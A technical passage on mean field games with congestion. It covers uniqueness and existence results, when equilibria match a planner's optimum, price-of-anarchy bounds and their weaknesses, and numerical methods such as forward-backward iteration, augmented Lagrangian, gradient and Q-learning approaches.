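This holds when crowding and effort are separate, and the function that Santambrogio's equilibria minimise is an example. In Lions's model the mixed derivative is 2kCp/(1 + m)^(k+1), which is nonzero wherever people are moving. No cost function makes this equilibrium the optimum of a planner's problem of the same form.

Achdou and Porretta (2017), in *Mean field games with congestion*, call it a "striking fact" that games with congestion cannot in general be written as such control problems. Proofs and algorithms that rely on minimising a single overall cost therefore work for the planner but not for the game.

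### How strong congestion can be before uniqueness is in doubt

A game can have a unique equilibrium even if that equilibrium doesn't minimise any overall cost. The usual proof takes two solutions and combines their equations into one integral. Both solutions have the same initial density, and the terminal cost either doesn't depend on the crowd or rises with the density, so the integral can't be positive. If its integrand is positive whenever the solutions differ, the two solutions must be the same.

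For the game, this works if every change δ in the density and every change r in the slope of u satisfy

(∂H/∂m)·δ² − m·δ·(∂²H/∂m∂p)·r − m·r·(∂²H/∂p²)r ≥ 0,

with strict inequality unless both changes are zero (the proof needs some extra care at places where the slope is zero). For the quadratic model with constant ℓ, dividing by C/(1 + m)^k turns the left-hand side into

k|p|²δ²/(1 + m) − 2km·δ·p·r/(1 + m) + 2m|r|².

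It is never negative if k·m/(1 + m) is at most 2. Any k up to 2 therefore passes at every density.

Achdou and Porretta attribute the condition to Lions and write it as a matrix. In this report's signs, the top left entry of that matrix is (2/m)·∂H/∂m. The 2015 paper by Achdou and Laurière has 2·∂H/∂m instead, but working through the proof confirms that the 1/m belongs there. For a cost with (1 + m)^k, both versions allow k up to 2. For a cost with (0.1 + m)^k, the correct limit is still 2, but the version without 1/m would allow k only up to 0.2.

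The mixed derivative drops out of the planner's calculation. Achdou and Laurière show that it is enough for H to be strictly concave in p and for m·H to be strictly convex in m. In Lions's model this again leads to k ≤ 1, together with a suitable condition on ℓ.

The limit for the game also depends on how the effort cost grows with speed. If H contains |p|^q instead of |p|², this cost grows like speed to the power q/(q − 1). The planner's limit stays at 1, while Achdou and Porretta's limit for the game becomes 4(q − 1)/q.

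| Power q of the slope in H | Power of speed in the effort cost | Limit on k, planner | Limit on k, game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 4/3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 1 | 0.67 |

The uniqueness proofs allow stronger congestion in the game than in the planner's problem when the cost of speed is quadratic, but not when it rises very steeply. These limits on congestion are sufficient conditions, so the solution may still be unique above them, but the proofs no longer guarantee it.

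### Existence of an equilibrium

Existence was easier to prove for the planner's optimum than for the equilibrium, because the planner's problem can be posed as minimizing a convex function. In their 2016 paper, Achdou and Laurière described existence for the game as an open problem, except in a stationary case with quadratic H and k = 1, where a special trick works.

Achdou and Porretta solved much of this problem a year later. They proved that the game has a weak solution for a period of any length if there is noise, 1 < q ≤ 2, and k is within the game's limit in the table. Their uniqueness condition, a version of the inequality above, then ensures that this solution is unique. Earlier results on smooth solutions generally needed a short period and restrictions on how fast the costs grow.

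They also treated costs with m^k instead of (1 + m)^k, which requires k < 2 when H is quadratic. In that version, moving through an empty place takes no effort. The backward equation then holds only as an inequality, and a separate identity for the total cost supplies the missing information.

More recent work gives smoother solutions in special cases. *Regularity and long time behavior of one-dimensional first-order mean field games* (2022) covers one-dimensional games with congestion and no noise. *Solving Mean-Field Games with Monotonicity Methods in Banach Spaces* (2025) proves that, for a class of costs with congestion exponents from 0 to 1, stationary games have strong solutions, which satisfy the equations at almost every point.

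Although the hall's values of k = 3/4 and q = 2 are well within the limits of Achdou and Porretta's theorem, the theorem does not strictly cover the hall, because it assumes a periodic space and the hall has walls and doors.

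## Checking whether the equilibrium is already optimal and how far off it can be

Agents respond only to the slope of u. If the external cost term E is the same at every point, it shifts the planner's u by the same amount everywhere, and the best action doesn't change. An equilibrium can therefore be optimal even though every agent imposes costs on others, as long as an agent would impose the same cost wherever it went.

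To test an equilibrium:

1. Solve the game for the density and the rule.
2. Use them to compute E(t,x), and E_T(x) at the final time.
3. At each moment, compare the values at different points.

If E or E_T varies from point to point, the equilibrium isn't optimal. Cardaliaguet and Rainer prove this for smooth costs and a crowd that moves with noise in a periodic space. If the equilibrium were optimal, it would also solve the planner's system, with some adjoint v. The same action would satisfy ∂L/∂a + ∇u = 0 in the game and ∂L/∂a + ∇v = 0 in the planner's problem, so u and v would have the same slope, and v − u would depend only on time. Subtracting one backward equation from the other then shows that E would also depend only on time.

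The evacuated hall fails this test. There, E is positive in the corridors, where people are walking, and zero wherever they stand still.

Noise matters in the proof because it puts some people everywhere. The test needs more care on roads, because some may be empty. If Pigou's second road took 3 instead of 1, everybody would use the first road in both problems, since the planner's marginal cost there would be 2, which is below 3. That equilibrium is optimal, although E is 1 on the first road and 0 on the second. With a few separate options, one has to compare private cost plus E across all of them, even the unused ones.

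An equilibrium that passes the test satisfies the planner's first-order conditions. If the planner's problem is convex, this makes it a social optimum.

### Potential games and Beckmann's energy

Some games minimise a single function, which makes it tempting to think that their equilibria are efficient. Take quadratic effort and a crowding cost f(m) that depends on the density at the agent's own position. Let G(m) be the integral of f from 0 to m, and consider the *energy*

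∫∫ [ ½|α|² m + G(m) ] dx dt + ∫ g(x) m(T,x) dx.

As in Santambrogio's models, the energy uses G(m) instead of the real crowding cost, m·f(m), and so leaves out the external cost. Minimising the energy therefore leads to the same equations as the game, which makes the game a *potential game*. If f rises with the density, G is convex, and every equilibrium minimises the energy.

Without tolls, the equilibrium minimises the sum, over all roads, of travel time integrated from zero flow up to the actual flow. Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten found this description of traffic equilibria in the 1950s, and Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) still use it in *Invariant Price of Anarchy* to model drivers in Zurich.

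On Pigou's roads the energy is m²/2 + (1 − m), and the total cost is m² + (1 − m).

| Share m on the first road | Energy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.531 | 0.8125 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.781 | 0.8125 |

The energy is lowest at the equilibrium, m = 1, where the total cost is the highest in the table. The energy leaves out the delay that later drivers cause earlier ones. If drivers join the first road one after another, and we count each driver's travel time as it stands when they join, the times add up to m²/2. With the delay to earlier drivers included, the total is m².

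For a power cost f = c·m^k, the energy includes only 1/(k + 1) of the actual crowding cost. The equilibrium is what a planner would choose if the crowding cost were reduced by the same factor. Symmetric costs between pairs of people also give a potential game, and its energy includes each pair's cost once, although both people incur it.

### Logarithmic crowding

The energy and the total cost can still have the same minimiser. If f = c·log m, then G = c·(m·log m − m). The density integrates to 1, so the crowding part of the energy is

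c ∫ m·log m dx − c,

and the crowd's real crowding cost is c ∫ m·log m dx. The two differ by a constant, so the same rule minimises both. In terms of the test, E = m·f′(m) = m·c/m = c at every point.

This cost suits a crowd in which each doubling of the density adds the same discomfort. A newcomer to a sparse place bothers each person there more, but fewer people are there to be bothered. With c = 1, one more person in a group of 50 raises each person's cost by log(51/50), or 0.0198, for a total of 0.99. In a group of 10, the increase is 0.0953 each, for a total of 0.95. The total approaches 1 as the group grows.

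Suppose people choose between two rooms, and the second has an extra cost of 1 because it is farther away.

| Crowding cost | Share in room 1, equilibrium | Share in room 1, planner |
|---|---|---|
| log m | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| m | 1 | 0.75 |

The only local cost that makes the equilibrium optimal at every density is c·log m, up to adding a constant or a cost that depends only on the place, because every solution of m·f′(m) = c is c·log m plus a constant. It is a strange congestion cost, though, because it is negative at densities below 1 and makes an empty place infinitely attractive.

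### A cost that nobody can avoid

A crowding cost F(m) that is the same everywhere, like the noise that filled the building, doesn't affect the equilibrium, but the planner can lower that cost by changing how agents are distributed. Cardaliaguet and Rainer show that the equilibrium of such a game is efficient from every starting density only if F is constant.

For example, let x be the rate at which a firm pollutes, and let every firm bear the cost ½x̄² per unit of time, where x̄ is the average rate. All firms start at x = 1, and changing the rate at speed a adds an effort cost of ½a² per unit of time. One firm can't affect x̄, so none of them changes its rate, and each has a total cost of 0.5 over a period of length 1. A planner would have all firms cut pollution together. The planner's problem is a standard linear-quadratic one, with the solution a = −tanh(1 − t)·x and a total cost per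 firm of ½·tanh(1) ≈ 0.381.

A shared cost of this kind also explains the whole loss in the spreading crowd. Each agent's position cost there was −(κ/2)[(x − μ)² + V], but its choices depended only on its distance from the average μ, not on the variance V. If the position cost were only −(κ/2)(x − μ)², the planner's equation would be P′ = P² + κ, the same as the game's, and the equilibrium would be optimal. Agents behave identically at equilibrium in both versions, but that behaviour is efficient only in the version without V. To tell whether a crowd's equilibrium is efficient, one therefore needs to know the costs that people bear without reacting to them, as well as how they behave.

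### Power costs

For f = c·m^k, the external cost is k times the private cost. On parallel roads with no fixed travel time, the equilibrium is still optimal. If two roads have travel times m and 2m, drivers settle where the times are equal, with 2/3 of them on the first road. The planner equates the marginal costs, 2m on the first road and 4m on the second, which gives the same split. In general, if every road's travel time is a multiple of m^k with the same k, each marginal cost is k + 1 times the travel time, so the split that equalizes travel times also equalizes marginal costs.

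Adding a fixed travel time to one road means the equilibrium is no longer optimal, because the planner's marginal cost doubles the congestion term but not the fixed time. Suppose the first road takes m and the second takes 0.5 + 2m, where m is the share of drivers on that road. The equilibrium puts 0.833 of the drivers on the first road, with an average time of 0.833. The planner would put 0.75 there, which lowers the average to 0.8125.

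The effort of moving has the same effect as a fixed travel time. Suppose everybody starts in room 1 of two equal rooms, a person's crowding cost is the share of people in their room, and moving to room 2 costs 0.4. People move until the difference in crowding is 0.4, which leaves 70% in room 1. The planner also counts the crowding each person adds for others, which doubles the weight on crowding but not on moving, so the planner leaves 60% in room 1. The total cost is 0.70 at the equilibrium and 0.68 at the optimum. If moving were free, the equilibrium and the optimum would both split the crowd evenly.

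In a moving crowd, then, a power cost passes the test only where the density is uniform. A crowd that starts evenly spread in a periodic space, with no reason to prefer one place to another, stays evenly spread in both the game and the planner's problem, so its equilibrium is optimal. If the crowd starts in a clump, the equilibrium is not optimal.

### The exact condition

Cardaliaguet and Rainer call a game globally efficient if, from every starting time and density, at least one equilibrium is optimal. For costs that separate into effort and crowding, they find exactly which crowding costs have this property:

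F(x,m) = 𝓕(m) + (δ𝓕/δm)(m)(x),

where 𝓕 is any twice differentiable function of the density. Terminal costs must have the same form. The variational derivative here is the one that averages to zero over the crowd, and this choice matters. Averaging both sides over the crowd shows that 𝓕(m) must be the average crowding cost.

To see why this works, recall that the derivative of the average cost ∫ F dm has two parts: F itself and the external cost. With derivatives that average zero, this reads

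δ𝓕/δm = F − 𝓕 + E.

If E is zero everywhere, rearranging gives the condition. Conversely, any cost that satisfies the condition makes E zero for every density. The condition does not involve the effort cost, so changing the effort cost cannot make an inefficient game efficient from every initial density.

The logarithmic cost c·log m satisfies the condition with 𝓕 = c ∫ m·log m dx. The derivative of 𝓕 is c·log m − 𝓕, and adding 𝓕 gives c·log m.

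One can also build an efficient cost from any desired total. Take three rooms with shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let 𝓕 be the sum of the squared shares, 0.38. The formula gives each person a cost of 2m − 0.38:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Average over the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowding cost, m | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Efficient cost, 2m − 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

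The average is the same, but the differences between rooms are twice as large. The number 0.38 is the sum of the squared shares, so it changes with the crowd. A newcomer to room 1 raises the costs of the people there but also raises the amount everybody subtracts, and the two effects cancel.

Few natural costs have this form. Cardaliaguet and Rainer show that if the crowding cost to a person at x is the sum of the effects φ(x,y) of people at y, the game is globally efficient only if φ doesn't depend on y, which means there is no crowding effect.

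They also conclude that a potential game is globally efficient only if F is zero. This doesn't contradict the logarithmic example, which is also a potential game, because they require F to be a derivative that averages zero. That requirement subtracts a constant from the example's cost, making it c·log m − c ∫ m·log m dx. Agents behave as they would with c·log m, because the integral is the same for everybody. But the average crowding cost is now zero for any density, so a planner would see no benefit in having agents spread out, and the effort they put into it is wasted. The constant is harmless in most uses of variational derivatives, but here it is part of each agent's cost.

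### Agents who affect each other only through a price

When a firm sells more, the market price falls slightly, and every other seller earns less. Buyers gain exactly what those sellers lose, so the lower price creates no net external cost if the planner counts both groups.

Suppose identical firms each make q units at a cost of ½q², and the market price is 1 − Q, where Q is the average output. Each firm takes the price as given, so it produces until its marginal cost q equals the price.

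| | Output | Price | Firms' profit | Buyers' surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Planner who counts everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Planner who counts only firms | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.222 |

The last row describes a cartel. If "total cost" includes the agents' costs but not the buyers', mean field control gives the cartel's solution, and the equilibrium looks inefficient because the agents don't exploit the buyers.

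*Propagation of Carbon Price Shocks Through the Value Chain* (Grbac, Pavarana and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equilibrium is optimal in a much richer model, where firms in several sectors buy inputs from one another, hire labour and pay a carbon price on their emissions. The proof writes the economy's surplus as one function, the sum of the firms' profits and the buyers' surplus. For fixed prices, this function is largest when each firm maximises its profit. For fixed inputs, its derivative with respect to a price is supply minus demand, so it is smallest at the prices that clear the markets. A point with both properties is a market equilibrium and the planner's solution.

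Such a point exists if production has no increasing returns, labour costs are convex, demand falls as prices rise, and production can be profitable in every sector. Under these conditions, the equilibrium prices are also unique. In the dynamic version, firms also choose when to default, and Grbac and colleagues use a similar planner's problem to prove that a mean field equilibrium exists.

They remark that the carbon price fully accounts for the harm from emissions, but this is true only if the price equals the harm. Their planner pays the same carbon price as the firms and ignores any damage beyond it, so comparing the two solutions would not reveal that the carbon price is too low.

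### Bounds on the loss

When E does vary, one would like to know how much the equilibrium loses, meaning its total cost minus the total cost at the social optimum. Cardaliaguet and Rainer bound the loss from both sides by the size of E. Choose the constants so that E and E_T average zero over the crowd, and let

S = ∫∫ E² dx dt and S_T = ∫ E_T² dx,

both computed at the equilibrium. Then

loss ≥ S²/C₁ + S_T⁴/C₂,

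loss ≤ C₃·√(S + S_T).

In the lower bound, S leaves out a short interval at the beginning and the end. C₁ depends on how long these intervals are, and all three constants depend on how smooth the costs are.

The lower bound holds even when crowding and effort don't separate. The proof uses a version of the small common change that lowers the total cost of an equilibrium. It moves some people from places where E is high to places where it is low, in proportion to m·E. A shift of size h lowers the total cost by about h times a multiple of S, and second-order effects add back at most a multiple of h². The best h is proportional to S, so the reduction is proportional to S². For the terminal term, people have to change places in a short time just before T, which takes extra effort and raises the power from 2 to 4.

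The upper bound also requires that effort and crowding enter the cost as separate terms, that the total crowding cost be convex in the density, and that the initial density be smooth and positive everywhere.

The two bounds leave a wide gap. If E is halved everywhere and the constants stay the same, the running part of the lower bound falls to a sixteenth of its value and the upper bound falls to half. The actual loss often shrinks by a factor between these two. These theorems don't cover the spreading crowd, because it has no noise and moves along a line, but there E is proportional to κ and the loss is close to κ²/6 when κ is small. Halving a small κ therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter. When κ is larger, halving it reduces the loss by a larger factor, from 0.109 at κ = 0.5 to 0.016 at κ = 0.25.

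The constants in the bounds are typically unknown in applications, so the bounds are more useful for identifying when the loss is zero or small than for estimating its size.

### A number from the equilibrium alone

For one common type of cost, a short argument does give a number. Suppose the crowding cost is f = c·m, effort is separate, and the crowd doesn't affect how people move. Write m* and m° for the densities at the equilibrium and the optimum. An agent at the equilibrium could switch to the planner's rule while everyone else stays put. It would pay the planner's costs for effort and position, and a crowding cost of ∫∫ c·m*·m° dx dt. At an equilibrium the switch can't be an improvement, so

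total cost at m* ≤ (costs other than crowding at m°) + ∫∫ c·m*·m° dx dt.

For any two numbers, m*·m° is at most (m°)² + (m*)²/4. Putting this into the integral gives

loss ≤ ¼ · (crowding cost at the equilibrium).

So if people in a game with linear crowding pay 40 for crowding and 60 for everything else, no planner could save more than 10. The same reasoning works for power costs, with a larger fraction in place of ¼:

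| Power k of the density in f | Largest possible loss, as a share of the equilibrium's crowding cost | Largest possible price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.385 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.535 | 2.15 |

The price of anarchy is again the ratio of the total cost at equilibrium to the total cost at the optimum, and its bounds hold only if the costs other than crowding aren't negative. These bounds are the same as the classical ones for roads, and Pigou's example reaches the first of them exactly. In the two-room example with a moving cost of 0.4, the crowding cost at equilibrium is 0.58, so the loss is at most 0.145, but the actual loss is only 0.02.

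### Exact results for linear-quadratic games

No such limit exists if the crowd affects how its members move. Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, calculate the loss exactly for a family of linear-quadratic models. In the version where agents interact only through their positions, an agent moves according to

dX = (b·X + b̄·x̄ + a) dt + σ dW,

where x̄ is the crowd's average position. Its running cost is ½[X² + (X − s·x̄)² + a²], and at the end it pays ½[X² + (X − s·x̄)²]. Agents therefore want to be near zero and also near s times the average, while their own position and the average position both push them away from zero.

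In both problems, agents respond in the same way to their distance from the average. The solutions differ only in how strongly they push the average itself towards zero. If the average action is −P·x̄, with P = P₁ in the game and P = P₂ for the planner, then

loss = ½ ∫ (P₁ − P₂)² x̄² dt,

where x̄ is the average position at the equilibrium.

When b̄ = 0, the loss is zero in three cases. If s = 0, the crowd has no effect on anybody. If s = 1, agents want to be near the average, and the external cost of a small step is the average of −(X − x̄) over the crowd, which is zero because deviations from the average cancel. If the crowd's average position starts at zero, it stays there in both problems. With s = ½ and a nonzero starting average, the loss is positive. When b̄ is positive, Carmona and colleagues find that a crowd with a nonzero average has zero loss only for very special combinations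 of the coefficients.

They show the price of anarchy only in graphs, but their formulas can be used to calculate it for the values they use: b = b̄ = σ = 1, s = ½ and T = 1, with everyone starting at 1. The total cost is 3.444 at the equilibrium and 3.352 at the optimum. The loss is 0.093 and the price of anarchy is 1.028. Although the costs are close, behaviour differs visibly. By the end, the average position has fallen to 0.47 in the game and to 0.29 under the planner.

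Raising b̄ sharply increases the price of anarchy, which is about 2.8 at b̄ = 10. An agent that moves closer to zero lowers the average, which slows everyone else's drift, but in the game its objective doesn't include this benefit to others. Carmona and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy goes to infinity as b̄ grows. It goes to 1 as the penalty on actions grows, since agents then hardly act in either problem, and as b grows, since each agent's own position then dominates its drift.

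### What is wrong with the ratio

This model shows a weakness of the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the equilibrium's total cost to the planner's. Noise scatters the agents and adds the same cost to both totals, so increasing σ moves the ratio closer to 1 even though the difference between the totals stays the same.

| Noise σ | Equilibrium | Optimum | Loss | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
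| 0 | 2.193 | 2.100 | 0.093 | 1.044 |
| 1 | 3.444 | 3.352 | 0.093 | 1.028 |
| 2 | 7.199 | 7.106 | 0.093 | 1.013 |

The more noise there is, the more efficient the equilibrium seems, although a planner could save exactly as much as before.

In the spreading crowd, both totals are negative, and the ratio is below 1 even though the equilibrium is worse. One could add a fixed cost to make the totals positive. Everybody pays it whatever they do, so it changes nobody's behaviour, but it determines the ratio:

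| Fixed cost added | Equilibrium | Optimum | Loss | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.669 | −0.779 | 0.109 | 0.86 |
| 0.78 | 0.1106 | 0.0013 | 0.109 | 85 |
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.221 | 0.109 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 1.331 | 1.221 | 0.109 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 9.331 | 9.221 | 0.109 | 1.01 |

Cardaliaguet and Rainer bound the difference for this reason, remarking that in their setting the ratio "does not seem to make much sense".

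Shilov and colleagues make the same objection for traffic. If every driver has to take the same access road before choosing between two routes, including that road in the analysis shouldn't affect how efficient the choice of routes is. But on Pigou's roads, an access road that adds 1 to every travel time lowers the price of anarchy from 1.33 to 1.14, and one that adds 10 lowers it to 1.02.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, push the objection further. For games with finitely many players and costs of the form ax + b, where x is the number of users, a classical theorem limits the price of anarchy to 2.5 if b isn't negative. They point out that a cost such as 2x − 1 is positive whenever there is at least one user and could easily result from fitting a line to data. Once they allow such costs, the price of anarchy has no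 upper limit, even with two players who have two options each.

For example, suppose two people choose between two machines, and a job takes 0.01 seconds alone and 1.01 seconds if the machine is shared. The cost is then x − 0.99, where x is the number of people using the machine. If each person tosses a coin, neither can do better by choosing differently, and the expected time is 0.51 seconds. With one person on each machine, a job takes 0.01 seconds, so the ratio is 51. Adding one second to every job lowers the ratio to about 1.5. In a mean field game the share of users can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a linear cost that is positive at every density can't have a negative constant term b. This rules out examples like this one for linear costs, but the ratio still depends on fixed costs.

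### A replacement, and its limits

Shilov and colleagues propose measuring savings instead of costs. An agent's saving is its reservation cost, at which it would rather not take part, minus its actual cost. Their *invariant price of anarchy* is the best achievable saving divided by the saving at the worst equilibrium. If the reservation cost on Pigou's roads is 2, the ratio is (2 − 0.75)/(2 − 1) = 1.25. An access road that adds 10 to every trip also adds 10 to the reservation cost, because people would be just as willing to make the longer trip, so the ratio stays at 1.25.

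This removes the dependence on fixed costs, but the ratio now depends on the reservation cost. With a reservation cost of 10 instead of 2, it would be 9.25/9, or 1.03. Unlike the choice of where a model begins, the reservation cost is a fact about people that one could try to measure. In their Zurich study, however, Shilov and colleagues assume that travellers have no convenient alternative and set the reservation cost high, which pushes the ratio of summed savings towards 1.

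They also vary how to combine the savings of different people. Adding them up assumes that one person's saving is comparable with another's. If only each person's own proportional changes are meaningful, they multiply the savings, and a planner who cares only about the worst-off takes the smallest. In an example with two travellers, they compare no toll with a toll of 4 on the congested road:

| How savings are combined | Ratio without a toll | Ratio with a toll of 4 |
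|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| Product | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| Smallest | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The toll can make the outcome look worse, better or no different, depending on whether welfare is measured by a sum, a product or a minimum. This is partly because travellers in this model pay the toll and get no refund. The choice of measure matters less when agents are identical, as in a mean field game. But even identical agents start in different places, and in the spreading crowd some of them are worse off under the planner's rule.

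For most mean field models, it is safer to report the loss than a ratio. If the loss is given in the units of the cost, alongside the total costs at the equilibrium and the optimum, readers can compute whichever ratio is appropriate. Losses in different units, such as minutes and euros, can't be compared between models.

All of these measures assume that the crowd reaches an equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues study large populations that adjust their routes step by step on networks whose travel times grow like the p-th power of traffic. If people react strongly to delays, the traffic never settles, and its average cost over time can be 2^p times the optimum. Such a factor can arise with two identical roads, each with travel time m^p when a fraction m of the drivers use it. At the equilibrium half the drivers are on each road, which is also optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1. But if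 everyone keeps switching to the road that was empty last time, they all share one road every time, and their travel time is 1 instead of (1/2)^p, which is 16 times as long for p = 4.

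## Computing both solutions and telling them apart

A single pass through time can't solve both equations, so the usual method is to guess the density or the rule, compute the other, and repeat until they agree. When the goal is an equilibrium, the guesses can keep alternating instead of settling, like drivers who keep switching to the empty road.

### Forward-backward iteration

1. Guess a path of densities m for the whole period.
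2. Hold m fixed, solve the backward equation from time T to time 0, and read off the best action at every time and position.
3. Solve the Fokker–Planck equation forward with this rule, which gives a new path m̂.
4. Replace m by (1 − w)·m + w·m̂, where w lies between 0 and 1, and go back to step 2. Stop when m̂ and m nearly agree.

For the planner, step 2 also includes E in the backward equation and E_T in the terminal condition. The other steps stay the same.

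With w = 1 the program discards the old path completely, and it often oscillates. Suppose people stand evenly along a corridor of length 1 with a door at each end. Each person's cost is the distance to the chosen door plus twice the share of people who choose the same door. If the forecast share at the left door is m, someone at distance z from that door prefers it when

z + 2m < (1 − z) + 2(1 − m), or z < 0.5 − 2(m − 0.5).

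The share that goes left is therefore the right-hand side, or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the right-hand side falls outside that range. The equilibrium is m = 0.5. But if the forecast is 0.01 too high, the response is 0.02 too low, and using that response as the next forecast gives a response that is 0.04 too high. The error keeps doubling until the whole crowd alternates between the two doors.

Damping (choosing w below 1) reduces this overreaction. If the response to a forecast error is s times as large and in the opposite direction, one round multiplies the error by 1 − w(1 + s), so the error shrinks if w is below 2/(1 + s). In the corridor, s is 2 for the game and 4 for the planner, because the planner counts crowding twice. Both solutions are 0.5 by symmetry.

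| Weight w on the new path | Error multiplied by, game | Error multiplied by, planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −4 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A weight that works for the game can thus fail for the planner, as 0.5 does here.

The undamped iteration converges if each round brings any two guesses closer together. According to Laurière and colleagues, this usually requires either a short period or costs and movements that depend only weakly on the density, and many games don't meet the condition.

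When identical agents have only a few options, the forecast may not converge even if each update gives the best response a fixed weight w below 1. For example, suppose drivers choose between two identical roads, and the travel time on each equals the share of drivers on it. If the forecast share on the first road is 0.6, every driver's best response is the second road. With w = 0.5, the forecast ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3.

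*Fictitious play* sets w to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in successive rounds, so the forecast is the plain average of all responses so far. If ties go to the first road, the forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.571 and so on, approaching 0.5. The responses never settle, because each one still puts everybody on a single road. Laurière and colleagues warn that, in general, the last rule fictitious play computes need not produce the averaged density. One has to construct a rule that does, which here is to choose a road by coin toss.

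Another remedy is to smooth the choice, so that better actions become more likely without becoming certain. This stabilises the iteration, but it may converge to a smoothed version of the equilibrium. *Online mirror descent* avoids that by adding up each action's values over all rounds before smoothing. A small but consistent advantage then grows, so the rule can concentrate on the best action.

### Augmented Lagrangian methods

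These methods minimise a convex function of the density m and the flow z, subject to the Fokker–Planck equation. They suit the planner's problem whenever the cost per point, m·L, is jointly convex in m and z. In the congestion model of Achdou and Laurière, this holds for exponents below 1.

These methods suit the game only if its equilibrium minimises a convex function. *Variational Mean Field Games* (Benamou, Carlier and Santambrogio, 2016) uses them for games in which the cost of effort is separate from a crowding cost f that rises with the density. They generally don't apply to games in which crowding makes movement more costly.

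The method works with u and with separate copies of the two derivatives of u that matter, ∂u/∂t + νΔu and ∇u. It starts from a guess for everything and repeats three steps:

1. Hold the copies, m and z fixed, and solve a linear equation for u over all times and positions at once.
2. Hold u fixed and choose the best copies separately at each time and position.
3. Correct m and z in proportion to the remaining difference between the copies and the actual derivatives.

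The crowding cost enters only in step 2, so when the cost of effort is separate from it, the same program can compute both solutions. The crowding term is m·f(m) for the planner and the integral of f from 0 to m for the equilibrium. When f(m) = m, these terms are m² and m²/2.

The crowding cost doesn't have to be smooth. Benamou and colleagues allow a hard cap, with no cost up to a density of 1 and an infinite cost above it. A cap makes no sense as a rule for individual agents, since one extra agent never pushes the density over the limit. Instead, the method produces a pressure that is zero below the cap and can be positive where the density has reached it. If agents count this pressure as an added cost of passing through full places, their own choices keep the density within the cap.

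Step 1 needs a grid, and the number of grid points grows quickly with dimension. With 100 points in each direction, a two-dimensional grid has 10,000 points at every time step, and a four-dimensional grid has 100 million.

### Gradient methods

Another method is to describe the rule by adjustable parameters, simulate the crowd, and change the parameters step by step to lower the cost. The result depends on how the program differentiates J(α; m), the cost of following the rule α in a crowd m. If the program accounts for how m changes with α, it differentiates the total cost and moves toward the planner's solution. If it holds m constant while differentiating and recomputes it only after each step, it searches for a rule that no single agent wants to change.

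On Pigou's roads J(p; q) = pq + (1 − p). With q = p throughout, the derivative is 2p − 1. With q fixed during differentiation, it is q − 1, which becomes p − 1 after setting q = p. Starting at 0.2, with steps of 0.25 times the derivative, the two programs go different ways:

| Step | Share, density moves | Average cost | Share, density fixed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.840 | 0.2 | 0.840 |
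| 1 | 0.35 | 0.773 | 0.4 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.756 | 0.55 | 0.753 |
| 3 | 0.463 | 0.751 | 0.663 | 0.776 |
| 10 | 0.4997 | 0.750 | 0.955 | 0.957 |

The average cost in the last column falls at first and then rises. This pattern is to be expected on the way to an inefficient equilibrium, though it might look like a bug to someone who monitors only the average cost.

The opposite mistake is easier to make. Suppose a program simulates thousands of agents who share one rule, computes the crowding from their positions, and minimises their average cost. Unless the programmer excludes the rule's effect on the crowding, automatic differentiation includes it in the gradient, and the program finds the planner's solution even if the programmer wanted to model selfish agents.

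The distinction also matters for methods that don't compute derivatives. Carmona and Laurière develop gradient methods for the planner's linear-quadratic problem that need only a simulator of the limit model or a finite population. The basic idea is to change the rule slightly, rerun the simulation and compare the costs. On Pigou's roads, with a share of 0.6 on the first road, changing every driver's probability of taking that road gives a slope of 0.2, so the planner wants fewer drivers on it. Changing only one driver's probability gives a slope of −0.4, so that driver wants to use the first road more.

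Thöni and colleagues differentiate through an equilibrium for another purpose, to find cost parameters that reproduce observed crowds. If Ξ(m,γ) is the density after one undamped round of iteration with parameter γ, then m = Ξ(m,γ) at the equilibrium, and

dm/dγ = (I − ∂Ξ/∂m)⁻¹ ∂Ξ/∂γ.

Suppose we add γ to the cost of the left door in the corridor. For a fixed forecast, the share of agents going left falls by γ/2. But this makes the door less crowded, which draws some agents back. Since ∂Ξ/∂m = −2, the equilibrium share falls by only a third as much, γ/6. Agents still take the density as given, so this remains a mean field game.

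### Learning at two speeds

*Reinforcement learning* finds a rule by trial and error, from observed moves and costs, without using the equations of the model. A standard method, *Q-learning*, keeps a table Q(x,a) with the expected cost of taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards. Later costs count for less, by a factor γ below 1 per step. When the agent moves from x to x′ at cost f, the program shifts Q(x,a) a little towards

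f + γ · (lowest entry for x′).

Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, added an estimate of the density to Q-learning. After every move, the program shifts this estimate slightly towards the agent's new state. They considered a long-run version of both problems, in which the density has stopped changing and costs depend on that final density.

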